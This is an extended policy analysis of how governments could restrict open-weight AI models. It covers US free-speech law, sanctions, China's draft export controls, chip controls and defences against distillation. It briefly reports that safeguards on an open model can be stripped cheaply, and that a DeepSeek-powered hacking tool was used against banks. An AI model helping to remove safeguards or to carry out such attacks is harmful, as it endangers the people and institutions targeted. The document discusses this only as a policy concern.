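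He also borrows law professor Orin Kerr's objection to *Junger*. The Sixth Circuit protected source code because it conveys ideas about programming, but Kerr objected that any object conveys information about itself. Handing someone a padlock to take apart may be the best way to explain how it works, but that doesn't make selling padlocks speech.

Rozenshtein, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield add in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* that no human writes the weights either. Trevino and Nikolich (2026) likewise conclude in *Securing the Weights* that sharing weights is conduct.

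The weakest step in the argument is the inference that a file of weights is not speech because nobody can read the numbers. Nobody can read a digital film or song without a machine either, and in *Corley* the judges remarked that a novel written entirely in ones and zeros would have the same protection as one in English. Rozenshtein could answer that a film file plays back what its maker put into it, while a language model produces answers that its maker never thought of. That is a better argument, but it concerns authorship more than readability.

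Some people also study weights as scientific objects. Bernstein won partly because he submitted statements from cryptographers who used source code to communicate, and the government offered no evidence against them. A researcher who published a model so that others could examine how it works might gather similar evidence. Such evidence would help less if a company released a frontier model mainly for people to use.

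Rozenshtein allows an exception that could be large. The government couldn't ban the sale of a video game just because its object code isn't speech, since players have a right to the game. Similarly, a ban on weights might violate the rights of people who use models to write or learn. He replies that most of them use closed or cloud-hosted models and don't need the weights. But in June 2026 Anthropic's customers lost two closed models overnight, which gives users a stronger reason to want a copy that nobody can switch off. Even so, courts may not apply strict scrutiny to a ban on these grounds. Salib argues in a law review article that AI output is nobody's protected speech, and that the First Amendment protects tools for speech, such as loudspeakers, less stringently than speech itself.

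### The case that language models are made of speech

In *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, Paradis (2024) argues that weights are data rather than instructions, unlike the algorithms that run a model. A language model's weights represent an enormous body of human writing. People chose that writing, and a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained only on MSNBC's.

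Paradis relies on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court explained that a company can be expressing itself when it curates other people's speech, even with algorithms and on a huge scale. He reasons that if the writing used to train a model is speech, and selecting that writing is also speech, the model should have as much protection as both. He would therefore apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict the size, development or distribution of language models.

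This argument is vulnerable because training blends the chosen texts into numbers from which most can't be recovered, whereas a reader can open an anthology and find its texts. Paradis concedes that a model abstracts its data far more than ordinary compression does, but sees no reason in existing law why that should matter. A court could easily find one in *NetChoice*, which was about posts that people could see.

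The second, more serious problem is that even if weights are pure speech, strict scrutiny doesn't follow automatically, because a law that ignores content gets only intermediate scrutiny. A rule against publishing any model that can take over a simulated company network, for example, wouldn't depend on whose transcripts the developer had used. Paradis also accepts that the government sometimes wins under strict scrutiny when national security is at stake.

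### Does it matter which danger the rule is about?

A rule about hacking would be easier to defend than one about biological weapons. A hacking test checks whether the model can break into a computer, which resembles the function of DeCSS. In a biology test, the model usually writes an explanation, and examiners judge how useful it would be to someone building a weapon. Mark and Scher think there is a real chance that courts would call such a test content-based and apply strict scrutiny.

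They think the government could still win, and cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). In that case the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving designated terrorist groups even training in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack the United States. The comparison is imperfect because the law covered people who worked with a terrorist group or under its direction, and a developer that publishes weights for everyone isn't working with anyone in particular.

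Foreign availability could matter here too, because under *Junger* the government has to show that its rule would reduce the harm. If an American company wanted to publish a model weaker than one that Moonshot or Zhipu had already released, stopping it would achieve very little. The government's case would be strongest against a model with a dangerous ability that no open-weight model yet had. Open-weight developers have been catching up quickly, so that case might get much weaker within a year.

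Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, is fairly pessimistic about the government's chances and says recent Supreme Court rulings have left it "a narrow path". By contrast, the Lawfare essay predicted that courts would uphold SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed. The bill would have required developers of the largest models either to certify that they had reasonably ruled out extreme dangers or to take precautions that would probably have prevented an open release. The essay compares the bill to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry summer, which is lawful even though it temporarily stops protesters from burning effigies. It also identifies versions of the law that could fail in court, such as one under which officials rejected every certificate without reading it.

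### A ban, a licence and a letter

Mark and Scher expect courts to protect the algorithms used to train and run models, because engineers write, read and discuss them. They do not expect courts to protect the weights, but they advise lawmakers to plan for that possibility. If weights are protected, an outright ban could be a prior restraint of the kind the Supreme Court rejected in the Pentagon Papers case. A licensing system with clear standards, prompt decisions and court review would be much more likely to survive.

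Their prediction about weights rests partly on a misreading of *Bernstein*. They write that the Ninth Circuit denied object code First Amendment protection, but the judges declined to consider whether object code was protected. The prediction may still be right, but *Bernstein* doesn't support it. Under the distinction between algorithms and weights, the government could also stop a company from publishing a finished model but might not be able to stop it from publishing the algorithms used to train it. Training costs help the government here, because few readers could afford to train the model themselves.

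In 1979 a district court in Wisconsin blocked *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper printed a letter on the same subject, so no higher court reviewed the order. To block the release of weights on similar grounds, the government would have to show that the particular file was comparably dangerous. A model that can reliably write working exploits is better evidence of danger than anything available when Mark and Scher wrote in 2025, but it is still far less dangerous than a hydrogen bomb.

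A letter from Commerce would be more vulnerable than a statute or a published rule. The June letters to Anthropic set no general standard for which models needed a licence, which left Commerce with discretion like that which troubled the judges in *Bernstein*. The Export Control Reform Act excludes Commerce's decisions from the usual form of court review, although a company can still bring a constitutional claim. The administration's wider framework for reviewing models may have similar problems. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI ...* (Conner, 2026) reports that the government had not published the framework by mid-October and that it was unclear which models it covered.

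In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech, but he would build First Amendment protections into any licensing regime regardless. A regime modelled on *Freedman* might specify publicly which test results would trigger the licence requirement, give officials 30 days to decide, and let the developer publish the weights if officials missed the deadline. To stop a release for longer, the government would have to persuade a judge.

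Such a system would be practical for frontier models because so few companies make them. An agency that receives a dozen applications a year can meet a deadline that would be impossible with thousands. But it might not be able to test a new model properly in 30 days, since people can keep improving a model after its release. A short deadline protects the developer but may allow the release of a dangerous model, which can't be undone. Mark and Scher also think Congress would have to pass a law creating the system, because the Supreme Court expects clear authorisation before an agency decides questions of great economic or political importance.

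### Could sanctions keep out foreign weights?

A separate law limits what the president can do about weights from abroad. In July Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported signs that the administration might ban the most advanced Chinese models. Most American sanctions rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets the president block dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency. Congress exempted information from these powers in 1988, in a provision named after Representative Howard Berman, and widened the exemption in 1994.

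Under the Berman Amendment, the president can't use IEEPA to regulate or prohibit the import or export of "information or informational materials", even indirectly. The exemption applies to any format or means of transmission. Its examples include publications, films, photographs, artworks and CD-ROMs, and the list is explicitly incomplete.

In 2020 two federal judges relied partly on the exemption to block President Trump's attempt to ban TikTok under IEEPA, because the videos shared on the app were informational materials. Congress later passed a separate law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it barred from American platforms. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025 (The Nation, 2025).

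No court has decided whether weights are informational materials. The broad wording favours someone who downloads Kimi K3, since the file contains information and the format doesn't matter. The government could reply that Congress listed things people read, watch or listen to, and that weights are closer to a machine part. The dispute about speech is nearly the same, but the user might win this one more easily, because the statute protects "information" and doesn't require anyone to have expressed an idea.

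The Treasury Department applies the exemption only to works that already exist in full when the transaction takes place. Published weights meet that condition, but replies from Moonshot's servers probably don't, because the model generates them on request. The exemption might therefore protect a free download of K3 but not a paid subscription to it or a contract under which Moonshot's engineers adapt the model for an American customer.

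The Supreme Court limited IEEPA in another way in February 2026, when it held that the law doesn't authorise tariffs (Congressional Research Service, 2026). That case didn't involve information, so it is only weak evidence of how the justices would read the Berman Amendment.

An American developer that received an export letter couldn't rely on the exemption, because the letter would be issued under a different law, the Export Control Reform Act. Congress could also avoid the exemption by passing a statute against particular foreign models, as it did against TikTok. But the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law largely because the app could send data about Americans to China. Weights can run on an American company's own servers without sending data to anyone, so the government would need another reason, such as evidence of hidden flaws.

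### The case that would settle it

A court will probably not decide whether the First Amendment protects publishing weights until a regulation stops someone from publishing or downloading them. An American company could sue if the Commerce Department told it not to release a model. A university researcher with a small model and a scientific reason to publish it would be a more sympathetic plaintiff, rather like Bernstein. The government would prefer to defend its regulation against a company whose model had just broken into a test network.

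If the government banned Chinese weights, American users could sue even though a developer in Beijing has no First Amendment rights. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The users would argue that they have a similar right to receive a model.

A ruling on another AI product might not settle whether the First Amendment allows a ban on publishing weights. In July 2026 xAI sued to block a Minnesota law against "nudification" technology, which produces fake nude images of real people. Mike Masnick, who writes for the blog Techdirt, considers the law far too broad. But a court could strike it down because of the images it covers, without addressing model weights.

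The government can also end a case before a higher court rules. It changed the rule in *Junger* and dropped its demand in *The Progressive*. Bernstein waited about four years for a decision from the appeals court, by which time a frontier model would be obsolete. For weights, the important ruling would therefore come in the first few weeks, when a judge decides whether the developer may publish while the case continues.

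These limits apply only to American authorities. The First Amendment would not prevent China from ordering Moonshot to keep its weights private, and it gives an American court no power to stop Moonshot from publishing them in China.

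## Can one country restrict weights that another country releases?

The last premise of the cost argument is that the governments concerned want to restrict release. China's government has jurisdiction over the developers of most of the strongest open-weight models of 2026. Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba publish from China, where American licensing rules can't stop them. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, and people have made more than 200,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models alone.

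If the United States banned its own developers from publishing weights, users could still download Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, an old problem in export control known as foreign availability. Just Security argues that such a ban wouldn't slow China down and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. The remaining options are for the Chinese government to stop the releases itself or for the US government to try to limit what Americans do with the weights.

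### Openness and control in Beijing

China officially supports open-source AI. Its cabinet, the State Council, has called for an open-source ecosystem with "international influence", according to the House Homeland Security Committee. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that the world must "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing". Some observers concluded that Beijing had decided in favour of open weights.

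Webster disagrees. Xi's line on open source came under the first of four "views" on AI, and the second was to "strengthen risk awareness, and ensure security and controllability". Xi ended the speech by calling for better safeguards against loss of control. Webster traces this pairing to a 2014 declaration by Xi that development and security depend on each other. A Chinese regulation on generative AI also directs the state to give the two equal emphasis. Webster thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance them.

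Chinese officials were discussing restrictions when Xi spoke. The Ministry of Commerce led closed-door talks that began in June, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, and the options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. Il Foglio's *Now it is China that wants to restrict the West's access* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that the ministry had asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether they could prevent foreigners from downloading weights. Foreign customers could still have used the models as a service, according to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*.

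The talks didn't stop Moonshot from publishing K3's weights on 27 July. They may have concerned ownership as much as downloads. *跑不了了，中国"AI禁令"震动全球* (荣, 2026), a Chinese magazine article, links the tighter policy to Manus, which developed an AI agent in China and then moved to Singapore. Meta agreed in December 2025 to buy Manus for at least $2 billion, but Chinese regulators blocked the deal in April 2026.

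### The draft of 16 October

On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the country's catalogue of technologies that companies may export only with a licence or not at all. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*, 23 of the additions are AI technologies.

China's draft export controls would ban exports of AI technology for generating and mutating malicious code. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the ban would also cover the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data, and agents that serve defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. The list of restricted exports includes AI-assisted discovery of software flaws and some AI chip designs.

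According to 荣, the core technology of a large model would also be restricted if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- It took at least 10^26 operations to train.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

The American Diffusion Rule used the same compute threshold. K3 probably falls below that threshold, but it exceeds the parameter threshold, as do Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and the closed model ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek's V4 Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but ranks in the top ten.

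Of these four, only ERNIE 5.0 would be restricted in practice, because the draft excludes technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. That exclusion covers the published versions of the other three.

New releases seem to get different treatment. Yicai reports that exports of open-source AI technology could qualify for "facilitating measures" such as automatic licensing. This suggests that a developer would need a licence to publish a new model above the thresholds, even if officials always granted it. An American developer needs no such licence. If the final catalogue works this way, developers will need Beijing's approval before publishing, and Beijing could later make licences harder to get.

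The draft doesn't cover foreigners who use a Chinese model through a website, an app or an API, or small models that run on a user's own device. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad could require a licence, with easier terms if the Chinese developer owns the cloud. This is nearly the opposite of American practice in June, when the Commerce Department cut off remote users of two closed models while its rules did not restrict published weights.

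The ministries took comments until 15 November, and the catalogue was still a draft in early December, but its registration requirement has applied since 16 October. Companies must register any deal that transfers a listed technology to a foreign owner or licenses its use abroad, including deals already under way.

On 22 October a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed this registration for both open releases and overseas licensing, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* that the account also said AI companies could continue their commercial work "as usual". Two registrations within a week suggest a light process, although state media had good reason to publicise easy cases.

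### What might change Beijing's mind

Webster is certain that the Chinese government could stop its companies from publishing weights. He therefore reads the release of K3 as a sign that officials found the risk acceptable, and considers what might persuade them otherwise.

Webster thinks the Chinese authorities are unlikely to act because dissidents start using open models against the Communist Party, though this is a common guess. Reaching many people on Chinese platforms means passing several layers of identity checks and surveillance, with or without AI. Developers also build some political restrictions into the weights. The best models can need millions of dollars of hardware to run at full capacity, which makes them a poor tool for an underground movement.

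He finds cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible trigger. When he wrote in mid-August, British and American testers had found K3 well behind the best closed models at hacking. About two weeks later Zhipu published GLM-5.3, which was much better at hacking. Beijing did not prevent the release, so dangerous ability alone was evidently not enough to make the government intervene.

However, the October draft suggests that the worry is growing. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that one of the commerce ministry's aims was to prevent the misuse of systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. If officials read the ban on such technology broadly, they could apply it to a general-purpose model that writes exploits. They would have an obvious reason to do so if someone used a Chinese open model to attack a Chinese bank or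 power company.

If Beijing closed the models, it would also lose a way to compete with American companies. Webster points out that cheap, capable open models put pressure on those companies' high prices, which may appeal to leaders who resent American chip controls. For now, the fifth premise fails for China because the government can restrict releases but has chosen to register them.

### American measures against Chinese models

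The US government has few direct ways to block model weights released abroad. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations that Americans can't supply with controlled goods and technology without a licence. Because the list restricts what Americans supply, Zhipu's place on it makes it harder for the company to buy American chips but doesn't stop Americans from downloading the weights it publishes.

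Sanctions could go further by forbidding Americans to do any business with a developer. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the administration could sanction Chinese companies found guilty of stealing intellectual property through distillation, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. On 19 October the Treasury imposed sanctions over trade secrets, as OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) records. These did not target the leading open-weight developers. The targets were five Chinese firms linked to a former Google engineer, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

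Sanctions, the strictest American measure, could have the least effect on developers with the most permissive licences. Large American hosting companies need a contract with Moonshot to sell access to K3, so sanctions on Moonshot could stop them from doing so. They need no such contract for DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which has a permissive licence.

The government has more control over what it buys. The Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products, including other companies' applications built on them, and to remove them from their systems. The order dated from late July, but the notice became public on 19 October, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the order covered 102 agencies and that there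 was no public evidence that any of them had been using DeepSeek.

The order does not restrict private use. Under the general federal rules on supply-chain risks in the eCFR, orders to remove a product can cover contractors and subcontractors, but not other private organisations.

Two other measures rely on persuasion. In September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory, which the House committees later drew on. In November, in the story carried by The Jerusalem Post, Reuters reported that the administration was considering requiring companies to disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. Officials hoped this would discourage use of these models while avoiding a ban that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

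The table shows how far each measure reaches.

| Measure | New download by a private company | Copy already renamed and built into a product |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | no effect | no effect |
| Sanctions | uncertain, because the Berman Amendment protects imports of information | no effect unless the seller still needs a contract with the developer |
| Federal procurement ban | no effect | removes it from agencies, if they can identify it |
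| Agency warning | may discourage it | may prompt a search, if the owner suspects it is there |
| Compulsory disclosure | makes it embarrassing | reveals it, if the company knows and tells the truth |

Most of the entries in the last column depend on somebody knowing what the product contains, which is often hard to find out. A company can fine-tune Qwen, rename it and sell it to a second company, which builds it into a customer-service tool for a third. Someone with both weight files can compare them, but a customer may see only the tool's replies. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, considers tracking such third-party products a major challenge even for the federal order.

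Known use of Chinese models may not be very alarming either. Airbnb, which uses Qwen in its customer-service agent, told Reuters that the few Chinese models it uses run only through approved American providers and that its data stays separate. That addresses the concern about data flowing to China, but not the concern about hidden flaws in the weights.

### The House committees' report

On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published the results of a joint investigation, the most detailed American case against Chinese open weights. The investigation began in April with letters to companies about their use of Chinese models. The committees then reviewed company documents and internal evaluations, received classified briefings, and held closed-door meetings with agencies, industry and academics. According to the House Select Committee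 on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), they also examined whether American strategy leaves companies to choose between expensive domestic models and cheap Chinese ones.

The committees found that Chinese models are already widely used across the American economy, but that much of this use is hard to track. They also found that companies adopt the models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and that no American open model competes at the same price and performance. The committees repeated the allegation that distillation explains much of China's progress. They described open release as a deliberate strategy to make other countries dependent, and warned that the models may behave in ways that ordinary tests don't detect.

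The finding about strategy is only partly convincing. The committees quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who described combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". They also point to state investment funds and subsidised computing that help developers survive heavy losses. This shows that the state sees an advantage in open release and helps to pay for it. But Moonshot started publishing weights because its closed model had flopped, which doesn't look like the result of a government plan.

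The committees have a stronger case when they warn that cheap models can become expensive later. Licences have become stricter, and the Chinese government has considered restricting foreign access. An American company could keep running the weights it already has, but it might have to pay for the next version or rebuild its product around another model.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the committees' 12 recommendations. The committees want an American open-weight initiative, systematic testing of Chinese models, and a ban on using them in federal contract work and sensitive functions of critical infrastructure. They also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. This would address renamed copies more directly than a ban, provided that every supplier in the chain knows what it bought and reports it honestly.

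Nothing in Smalley's summary would stop a private company from downloading K3 for ordinary business. The chairmen put much of their effort into competition, urging President Trump to back low-cost American models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. In September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported that Congress was already considering a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

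### The dispute of July 2026

Reports in July that Washington might restrict Chinese weights had already divided the industry. Woodward and Rogoyski write that OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied against Chinese open models while other companies defended access to them. However, OpenAI later signed the main letter defending open weights, and Anthropic denies ever having advocated a ban.

The best argument for acting early comes from the House committees' comparison with Huawei. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The committees expect AI models to be even harder to remove because, unlike network equipment, they can't be found by physical inspection. A restriction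 causes little disruption while few products depend on Chinese weights, but the disruption grows with every company that adopts them.

The committees also fear misuse. They estimate that someone could strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars of computing, and they cite break-ins at South Korean banks in September and October. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. But a ban on American use would not have stopped the break-ins, because the attacker could have downloaded the model anywhere. The risk of dependence is therefore a much stronger argument for restriction than the risk of crime.

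On 22 July the Little Tech Association, a group that represents startups, wrote to the president's science adviser and the commerce secretary on behalf of 179 founders and member companies. It argued that rules should depend on what a model can do, who uses it and how, and not on whether its weights are public. It accepted stricter requirements for government and critical infrastructure when a company under a foreign adversary's control develops or operates the model. But it opposed applying them to an American firm that runs public weights on its own servers, unless the foreign developer keeps some control or remote access, or can see the data.

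That distinction fits the technology well, since a downloaded copy sends no prompts back to its developer. The startups also make a strong practical argument that a ban would take useful models away from law-abiding American firms while their foreign competitors and criminals kept them.

The joint statement that Microsoft hosted, dated 24 July, put more emphasis on security. Its signatories, including Nvidia, Meta, IBM, Palantir and the Linux Foundation, argued that defenders need models as capable as their attackers' to simulate, detect and respond to attacks. They also warned that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders can't inspect. The signatories had commercial reasons to defend open weights, but the June letter to Anthropic gave them a good example.

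### Open weights as insurance

The same episode worried governments outside the United States and China. Businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost access to Anthropic's models without warning, including those that used the models through large cloud companies. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that countries without frontier developers should treat open weights as a hedge, because no foreign government can switch off a copy that runs on local machines.

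Running and adapting open models domestically costs a country much less than training its own frontier model. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of domestic infrastructure for running models on sensitive government work at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open model to a national language costs a few million more. Training a frontier model would cost billions. Much defensive work, such as sorting security logs and reviewing code, doesn't need the best model.

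A saved copy of K3 offers only partial protection. It will keep working, but it will fall behind the models that attackers use, and a government may distrust its origins. The protection also depends on China continuing to publish weights and on the United States not telling its allies which foreign weights they may use. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that if Washington did that, a country's closed and open options could end up under the same jurisdiction. They advise countries to keep the weights they have lawfully obtained, along with the hardware to run them, rather than rely on a download site. Each country that does so makes a later attempt to withdraw a model even less likely to succeed.

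### What an agreement would need

If the United States and China both restricted releases, they could control most of the supply. In the earlier example of 12 developers, American rules that stopped five of them still left a 52% chance that somebody would publish within a year. An agreement that stopped 11 would leave a 10% chance.

The two governments would first have to agree on which models to cover. A test of dangerous abilities, such as turning software flaws into full control of a computer, would identify risky models better than a compute threshold. Each side would then have to trust the other's results or let outsiders test unreleased weights, and developers would worry that outside testing might let a rival get a copy.

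The US and Chinese governments would also have to make their own companies comply. China could probably do this by order, but the United States would need a rule that survived a First Amendment challenge.

Violations of an agreement to restrict releases would be unusually easy to detect, because nobody can publish weights in secret. But by then the release could not be undone, and a government could claim the weights were stolen. Developers elsewhere, such as Mistral in France, would have to join once they came close enough to the frontier. China would give up foreign users and a way to undercut American companies, so it would probably want something in return, perhaps looser controls on chips.

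The United States and China have agreed to keep humans in control of decisions about nuclear weapons, and in September they set up an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI, according to AsiaOne. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology* (2026) reports that the agreement to begin AI discussions followed a visit by Xi to the United States and came alongside a deal to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods. Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that when China's commerce ministry protested against the federal ban in October, it asked Washington to make good use of the dialogue.

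None of these accounts mentions limits on publishing weights. The subject may be most likely to come up through the incident channel, since an attack using a downloaded model could give both governments a reason to discuss how the attacker got it.

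## If copying cannot be stopped, what can still be controlled?

Without an agreement between Washington and Beijing, a government worried about dangerous open-weight models has to control what people need to train or run them, rather than the weights themselves. To train a model, a developer needs chips and data, and often answers from a stronger model. After the weights are published, anyone who wants to run a very large model at a useful speed still needs a lot of hardware. Governments or companies have some control over all of these, though usually only for a while.

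### Controls on chips and data centres

A model must be trained before its weights can be released, so American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which have targeted AI since October 2022, also limit which open weights exist. Until recently the restrictions left a large gap, because Chinese developers could rent the same chips in other countries.

BIS tried to close the gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November. It restricts access to computing power for companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced American chips to any data centre in the world if it knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to such a company. A data centre that already has its chips needs a licence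 before it takes on such a customer, and centres already serving one have 90 days to get one. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, unless the buyer is American-owned, because BIS sees a high risk of diversion there.

The same rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the repeal removed ECCN 4E091, the entry for closed model weights. Commerce would now have to write a new entry before it could require export licenses for weights as a class.

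"Significant" computing power means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) gives the same figure. On the earlier assumptions about chip speed, 750 H100s perform about 1.1 × 10^21 useful operations per hour.

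| Training run | Operations | Time on 750 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 4 months |
| Kimi K3, if trained on 50 trillion tokens | 3.1 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| The $140 million run priced earlier | 10^26 | 10.6 years |

High training costs make this control stronger. A developer can still train something like V3 below the limit, but training K3 would take three years, and nobody will wait that long. Software progress weakens the control. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling by a factor of 2.8 each year, 750 chips will be able to train a model as capable as K3 in four months by early 2029.

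The limit applies to each data centre, or each group of linked ones, so a developer might get around it more quickly by renting less than the limit in several places. That would be awkward for one large training run, whose chips constantly exchange data, but easier for the experiments that use most of a developer's research compute. Smuggling also continues. Gomes cites a network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips before American prosecutors broke it up. At about $30,000 each, that is some 5,000 chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions a much larger case, in which the Chinese company Megaspeed was involved in $12 billion of chip deals with Nvidia and some of the chips may have gone to China.

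### Have chip controls slowed Chinese developers?

In mid-2025, AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) judged that restrictions on chipmaking machines had badly hurt China's own chip industry, but that export controls had "not seriously slowed improvements in Chinese model quality". The US commerce secretary expected Huawei to make only 200,000 AI chips that year, while China had legally imported about a million weakened Nvidia chips the year before. Chinese models still scored close to American ones. A year later, the German broadcaster DW put China's lag at a few months, down from as much as five years.

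The controls may have had an effect even if the lag is shrinking, since Chinese developers might have done better still with more chips. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but bans on chip shipments were. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* agrees that Chinese startups are short of computing power, but also blames their limited capital. KIberblick cites a report that Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to K3's development, which may even be evidence that the controls would have worked without the rental gap.

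Stronger signs of a slowdown appeared in November 2026. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quotes unnamed people familiar with Moonshot and Z.ai, two of the main open-weight developers. Moonshot expected the gap between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all access to chips abroad. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November, but the new rule could delay it until 2027. According to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026), Tencent also announced that its next model would be late, and an analyst at Counterpoint Research attributed the delay to the chip controls.

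Most of this is a forecast, and a company that is behind schedule has an incentive to blame Washington. The rule took effect only on 19 November, so it can't be the main reason GLM-5.5 missed its November date. Z.ai also launched another model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November. It has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, matches models with 2 to 3 trillion.

Moonshot and Z.ai are both adapting to the controls. Constantin (2026) writes in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* that Moonshot is trying to rent more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. The rule also covers Europe, so Chinese chips are the more promising alternative, and Z.ai has already switched on part of a data centre that uses them. The controls will probably delay each generation of these developers' models by months for as long as Chinese chips remain scarce.

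Chip controls also burden data-centre operators, who have to investigate who owns their customers. Some operators in Asia are looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. The controls may also encourage the open releases that worry Washington, since a shortage of chips is one reason to publish weights. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from a US congressional commission on China, describes a Chinese AI sector that is constrained "to some extent" by chip controls and has organised itself around open development.

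### Making closed models harder to copy

Developers of closed models try to prevent distillation by checking who their customers are, looking for accounts that query the model in suspiciously systematic ways, and hiding much of the model's reasoning. In September, according to Constantin, Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot. If each exchange were 1,000 tokens long, they would contain nearly six times as much text as was used to distil R1 into smaller models.

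The defences seem to have had some effect. People familiar with the companies told Reuters that such safeguards had slowed Moonshot's work and contributed to the delay to GLM-5.5. If distillation cuts the compute a follower needs fourfold, as in the earlier example, blocking it completely would delay the follower until the cost of training had halved twice. That would take about a year, including the effect of cheaper chips. Real defences don't block all distillation, so the delay is likely to be shorter.

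They also depend on every company with a strong model taking part. Moonshot has reportedly begun to distil Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy. It wouldn't need an account to distil Muse Spark Open, since Meta has published the weights. Rising training costs make the problem worse in one respect, because a follower saves more by distilling and will go to more trouble to do it.

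Honest customers must pass identity checks, and their accounts are occasionally suspended by mistake. Hiding the model's reasoning probably hurts them more, because it makes wrong answers harder to diagnose.

### Tests and duties before release

A developer's last chance to find a dangerous ability in a model is before it publishes the weights. The European Union's AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. Below that threshold, developers of free and open-source models are exempt from much of the paperwork. Above it, they must do what developers of closed models must do, which is to test the model, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. Özcan and colleagues describe a voluntary code that helps developers comply. The code's premise is that nobody can monitor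 published weights, and it concentrates on safeguards before release, documentation, and warnings to people who build on the model.

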